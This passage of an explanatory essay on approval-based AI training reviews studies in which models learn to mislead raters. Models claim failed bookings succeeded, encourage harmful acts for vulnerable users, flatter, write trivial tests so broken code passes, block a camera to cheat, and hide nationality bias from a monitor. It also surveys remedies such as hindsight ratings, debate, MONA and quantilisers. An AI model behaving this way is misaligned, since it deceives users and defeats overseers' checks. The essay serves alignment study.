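References can mislead in the same way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell whether an answer is properly sourced or only looks that way unless they check the references, which takes a lot of work.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests the problem came from the reward, since the same training procedure worked when the reward was accurate.

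### Does the result hold up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems with the reading task. The code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but could do little to make the answers more accurate. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

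They then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer language model, asking for reasons before the answer, and giving the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. With the newer model and the stories shortened again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lack of improvement, but the original decline must also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

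The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut about a third of the prompts short and limited answers to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained under that limit may learn to write dense code to fit, which would also make its programs harder to read.

Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in training software. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time can't check long documents either. The concern is realistic, but their raters did have the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate.

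The replication is good evidence that RLHF can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the information it needs, but it covered only one of the three setups and used no human raters. The retrained model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers may have become more convincing. A model can become more accurate and also harder to correct when it is wrong. The false-positive rates in the table therefore illustrate what can happen when a reward favours good arguments without access to the facts, and they may well be higher than those of ordinary RLHF.

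### Training on simulated users

Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk clear in theory and say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback. One of them, Carroll, had co-led an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on ratings like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a chat service. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

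In each round, the software collected conversations and trained the model to make the best-rated responses more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected harmful behaviour to earn approval:

- A user wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage it.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of it.
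- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gives better ratings if they enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead.
- A user's question reveals a political opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The booking case closely resembles the installation log that hid failures. Claiming success is an example of deceptive inflation. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model already had safety training and had behaved well in nearly every situation. It also appeared in models from another family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

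At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the drug-use setting and others like it more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

An average rating would hardly reveal this, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Among the other users, 80% approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement. Among the vulnerable users, 40% approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement.

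| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 79.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 80.2% |

Targeting vulnerable users raises approval by one percentage point. A company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which is harder to recognise as deception. Mixing in safety examples worked poorly even when they made up 75% of the data.

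The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests). When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger behaviour aimed at so few people.

These results are limited evidence about real services because the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users would reward, and they describe the setting in which users come to enjoy a harmful act as unrealistic. Their descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that those users were gullible, although the researchers report that targeting occurred without the hints too. They argue that the results are still relevant because only a few real users need to give such feedback. That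 is plausible, but the experiment can't measure how many do. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its ChatGPT service, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realised that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

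OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the longer post of 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones to memory and to how recent the training data was. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

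A small change in reward weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when thumbs ratings reach a third of the total, even though each answer's two component scores stay the same.

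OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on other dangers, such as misuse by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Expert testers hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, but some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

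OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and usage figures, so it was likely to share the weakness of the new reward. The testers could compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written guidelines, which explicitly discourage sycophancy and didn't depend on users' approval.

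This episode is the best evidence here of the failure in a product used by real people, but it comes from OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, which doesn't include measured rates of sycophancy or results from removing one change at a time. OpenAI says user feedback probably amplified the shift, but we can't separate that effect from those of the other changes based on its account. The episode is also evidence against the view that approval-based training inevitably leads to flattery. OpenAI considered the restored version more balanced, and says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

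### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues describe earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational. They offer a mathematical account of when the increase should happen. It applies to training with a KL penalty. If training reaches its ideal result, each answer's probability changes as follows:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of optimisation, equal to 1/λ in the earlier formula for the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and a correction earns 0.5, the share of agreeing answers rises to 54% at β = 2 and 76% at β = 4. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share would be 7% at β = 4. The same bias in the reward therefore has much less effect on a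 model that already corrects the user almost every time.

Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, so it can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. Suppose a model agrees with the user in 30% of its answers and corrects them in the rest. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 2, for an average of 0.2. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers reduces agreement to about 13%, but choosing the best of 100 raises it to about 95%, because 100 answers nearly always include an agreeing one that scores 2. A test with little optimisation could therefore make the reward appear to discourage sycophancy, even though stronger optimisation would increase it.

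In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement with a false belief, and that this bias shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They trace the bias to raters who prefer agreement to correction.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Experiments with real people suggest that language models trained on approval often show the same failure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. In one set of Reddit posts, the writer had described a conflict and other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

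Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse their behaviour or not. Those the chatbot endorsed were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source more.

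Of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% contained an apology or admission of fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Telling people that a response came from an AI made them rate it lower but didn't reduce its influence. In the study of real conflicts, nobody independently established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so people's dislike of criticism may explain part of the difference in ratings.

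In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not significantly higher for information.

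This choice alone doesn't show that people made a mistake, because someone may reasonably want comfort more than advice. A longer experiment ran for three weeks with 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal matters with one of the three chatbots every other day, while others used none. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, with an average score of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot.

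Participants didn't spend less time with other people, and the researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well participants felt understood by others. The drop in satisfaction is small, but it suggests that a chatbot can change the standard by which people judge their other conversations. Unlike the recommender simulations, this study had real participants. It doesn't show that training would lead a chatbot to exploit the effect, since the researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions.

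### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Cheng and colleagues published their results in March 2026 but tested models from the generation of GPT-4o, so their figures can't show whether later models are better or worse. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would be prepared to block a release over a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. Those changes address the checks that failed in April 2025, but neither of its posts includes a rate of sycophancy to measure progress against.

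A lower score on a public test would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained could score normally on such tests while misleading a small group of users. A more informative comparison would ask old and new models about the same personal conflicts, vary what the user seems to want to hear, and report results separately for users who appear especially dependent on the answer.

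## Can approval be made a more reliable training signal?

People usually rate a chatbot's answer before they have acted on it. Their rating therefore depends partly on what they expect to happen, and the answer itself can make them too hopeful. A shopper who wants an 8K television will be pleased when a chatbot falsely says that a model has 8K resolution, and will discover the error only when the television arrives.

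### Asking after the outcome is known

One remedy is to ask for the rating after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people suffer bad ones to collect data, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) proposes simulating them. A chatbot answers a user's questions about three products, and the user decides whether to buy one. A second language model, called the world model, then generates what happens next, such as whether a television the user bought meets their requirement. An evaluator who has seen this outcome compares the conversation with another and picks the better one. These choices then serve as the training signal, as in ordinary RLHF.

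Designers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so that nothing the chatbot claims can change the simulated television. An inaccurate world model still adds errors to the ratings, but lying doesn't raise the chatbot's ratings. Rating in hindsight narrows the gap between approval and the goal, A − G, by removing the part that comes from a bad forecast.

How much a rating can still miss depends on how long the evaluator waits. If γ is the discount per step and each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, then after N steps of hindsight a comparison between two policies is off by at most:

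γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with 50. The formula assumes that evaluators see and value those steps correctly.

In the main test with people, 200 participants each shopped for a product with a required feature. Only the chatbot could see which products had it. A purchase without the feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and less if a cheaper suitable product was available. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

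| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is almost the same for both chatbots, so a company that collected only immediate ratings couldn't have told them apart.

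This is strong evidence for a simple kind of task. The outcome was one checkable fact, known within minutes and closely tied to what the shopper wanted. Career outcomes take years to emerge and depend on much besides the advice someone received, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of events. The ratings used in training also came from a language model playing the shopper.

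In one simulated test, hindsight raised the true value from −0.71 to 0.18 but lowered the average satisfaction rating from 0.97 to 0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1. A team choosing by ratings would therefore have released the chatbot trained without hindsight, which was worse for users. The quality of the world model mattered less, since the true value was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model also simulated the outcomes.

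Asking for approval later doesn't help if the person still can't see the outcome. An observer who watches the robot hand from the same camera for another minute may still believe that it is holding the object. Participants in the shopping study who didn't buy anything got no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. Later ratings can also reward a system for changing the rater, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

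### Helping the observer judge

If nobody can wait for the outcome, designers can try to improve the judgements people make now. A model can write a critique of an answer, so that the observer checks a few alleged faults instead of searching the whole text. Two models can debate, each defending a different answer, while the observer decides which is right. The winner would receive the reward in training. Designers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the better strategy. They can also break the work into parts small enough to judge one at a time. All three methods are meant to narrow A − G by bringing the observer's approval closer to what it would be with more knowledge or time.

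In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

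Accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate therefore corrected many mistakes, but it left people only about eight percentage points more accurate than guessing. Taking a weighted vote among several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a smaller gain on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the accuracy of their 68 participants, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, from 63.2% to 70.1%, removing about a fifth of their errors. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

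That small overall change hides large movements in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | What the adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

When an adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the judges who had been right gave up their answer. A critique is also one-sided, so a persuasive but false one could presumably lead people to reject good work. Debate lets the other side reply. Among participants with mainstream views, a right answer became a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser and 8.6% of sessions with debate.

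The main drawback is time. Each of these COVID-19 tasks took about 11 minutes, while the observers of the backflip needed less than four seconds per comparison. Developers would like a cheaper AI model to do the judging, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results when they tried this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic because AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. The findings are compatible, since a model can judge more accurately than people and still gain little from a debate.

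Neither study trained the debaters to win, and training is when they would learn a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that did train debaters. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that models exploited the reward less when trained with debate than with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

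Breaking work into parts gives an observer more chances to make a mistake. If they judge each of ten parts correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will judge all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. Parts that each look acceptable may also add up to bad work. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which an AI rater checked for correctness. It then wrote a program, which scored a point for each test it passed. When asked for a program that sorts a list, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, and the program passed them all even though it couldn't sort a list.

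### Approving each step in advance

The model learned to write easy tests because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Easy tests made the next step's reward easy to earn. Farquhar and colleagues remove this credit. In their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), an overseer rates each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training then makes each action score as highly as possible on:

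immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the action's future value

The system can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer understood the purpose of each step. In effect, MONA turns the approval-directed agent that Christiano proposed in 2014 into a training procedure.

Their simplest experiment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The program should push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every move, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The program can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole undetected, and then pushing in the first.

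Suppose, using invented lengths, that the honest route takes 5 moves and earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, while the cheating route takes 15 moves and earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. The overseer values a position by how quickly the program could finish honestly from there. After a first move towards the hole, an honest finish takes 4 more moves, so the estimate is 0.96. After a first move towards the camera, suppose an honest finish would take 6 more.

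| First move | Immediate reward | Overseer's estimate | MONA score | Total reward over the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Towards the camera | −0.01 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.85 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the move towards the camera because it uses the values in the last column, while MONA uses the column before it and favours the move towards the hole. The overseer rates the first move towards the camera lower simply because it is a detour, and doesn't need to know that the camera can be blocked.

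The experiment's results matched this calculation. Programs trained with MONA pushed in one box, and those that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. Training with MONA even corrected a program that had always cheated at the start. However, the overseer's estimates came from software that already knew the perfect honest solution. When the researchers added random errors to the estimates, the programs solved the task less reliably unless they were allowed to plan further ahead, which also made the cheat easier to discover.

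MONA prevents a system from exploiting A − G over several steps, but it doesn't make the overseer's judgement of each step more accurate. A flattering answer takes one step, so MONA can't prevent sycophancy. It also wouldn't stop the robot hand's feint if observers judged a whole attempt as one action. Farquhar and colleagues argue that faults within a single step are easier to notice, and advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

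#### What performance is lost?

In another experiment, a language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only its summary. The model wasn't supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances pointed to the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

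The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, which the monitor did not detect. MONA's lower score was not a drawback here, because the extra reward came from discrimination.

MONA would also rule out good strategies that an overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so MONA would be unlikely to teach it. In theory, a MONA system does at least as well as an expert if its estimates are based on how that expert would finish the task, but it may fall well short of what unrestricted training could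 find. Writing in 2025, the researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in 2020 that an overseer's forecast can be wrong too. If an AI system writes the opening paragraph of a book, the overseer may imagine a fine book and approve, without realising that the book would turn into propaganda. Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, raised this objection with David Lindner, who worked on MONA. He also asked why MONA's test-writing model hadn't written easy tests anyway, since easy tests can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was that the AI rater slightly preferred thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a rater without that preference. MONA therefore removes the reward for setting up a later cheat, but it still needs some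 other preference that favours the honest step.

#### Should the overseer see the outcome?

MONA and hindsight feedback give opposite advice on whether to judge an action before or after seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval, instead of asking a rater about the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though training still optimised each step separately. They conclude that for very capable future systems it would be safer to judge actions in advance and to use other methods against faults within a single step.

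The difference is partly in what the outcomes measured. In the shopping study, the outcome was whether the product had the feature the shopper needed, which was close to the goal. In the loan task, the outcome was agreement with biased data, so using it brought the bias back. Hindsight is therefore better when the outcome shows whether the goal was met and the system can't tamper with it. Advance approval is safer when a system can influence how its success is measured, as with the camera.

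### Searching less hard

The remedies so far try to improve the reward or the way training uses it. A quantiliser accepts that the reward has errors and limits how strongly the system can pursue them. It needs a trusted distribution, such as the choices that careful people would normally make. It ranks these by predicted approval and picks at random from the top share, q, keeping their relative frequencies. As the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) implies, ignoring ties, an option in that share has the probability:

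new probability = trusted probability / q

Every other option has zero probability. With q = 10%, no option can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

Suppose a careful film critic would recommend any of 1,000 films with equal probability. The true values of 999 of them are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the system predicts these correctly. It predicts 50 for the last film, whose true value is −50 in one case and 50 in the other.

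| How the system chooses | Chance of choosing the last film | Average value if the prediction is wrong | Average value if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| The highest prediction | 100% | −50 | 50 |

Choosing from the top 10% gets most of the value of the ordinary films and nearly always avoids the last film, whether that film is bad or really is excellent. The system can't distinguish the two cases because it makes the same prediction in both.

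The limit on each option's probability also limits average harm. A quantiliser with q = 10% can cause, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the critic's own choices. A KL penalty doesn't give this protection against the rare, enormous errors described earlier.

*Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected any of the apples. The difficulty is finding a distribution of actions that is safe enough to sample from in this way. For a robot hand, real grasps by skilled operators might include almost no feints. The hand's own early movements wouldn't be safe, because they include accidental feints, and picking from the best-rated tenth could make feints up to ten times as common.

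Repeated use also weakens the limit. If a harmful plan takes three separate decisions and each step of the plan can become ten times as likely, the whole plan can become 1,000 times as likely. A plan that the trusted distribution would produce once in a million attempts could then occur once in a thousand.

Farquhar and colleagues add that it is hard to know which share to choose from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that optimising less strongly, in general, probably isn't worthwhile because it restricts useful planning as much as harmful planning. The table supports that objection for tasks that depend on finding a rare, excellent option, such as discovering a drug. The objection is weaker for choosing tonight's film, where a good option is nearly as useful as the best.

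### Is judging easier than doing?

The form of approval that Farquhar and colleagues expect to suit MONA best relies on the claim that people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to devise it and carry it out. The other remedies rely on similar claims. Hindsight feedback depends on people recognising a good outcome when they see one, and debate depends on them being able to tell which side has the better argument, even if they could not have made it themselves. Quantilisers require the least human judgement, since someone only has to judge whether to trust the distribution as a whole.

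The claim clearly holds for the backflip, which people judged in seconds although nobody could have demonstrated it.

Approval of a film is more reliable when the person gives it after watching. Before watching, Anna has only a title, a thumbnail and a description, and the service may predict her reaction better than she can. Training the service on her advance approval would therefore rely on her weakest judgement. After watching, she can easily say whether she liked the film, but she can't say whether a documentary would have been a better choice unless she watches that as well.

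The claim is weakest for work that the observer can't follow. One serious error is enough to reject a proof or a program, but approving it requires confidence that there are none, which can take as much skill as writing it. Debate is meant to help by reducing a long piece of work to one disputed point. That fails if the judge can't follow the point either, or if a dishonest debater spreads an error so thinly through a long argument that the opponent can't locate it. In Carro and colleagues' study, participants judged short statements about unfamiliar subjects, with capable models arguing both sides, and still chose the false one about 42% of the time.

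People can sometimes recognise success without understanding how a system achieved it, as they can in Go. The experts misjudged AlphaGo's move, but anyone could see who won the game without judging it. A long-term plan for a country's economy has no final score, and its effects may never be separable from everything else that happened. An observer who can't follow the plan therefore can't approve its steps in advance or learn much by waiting for the results.
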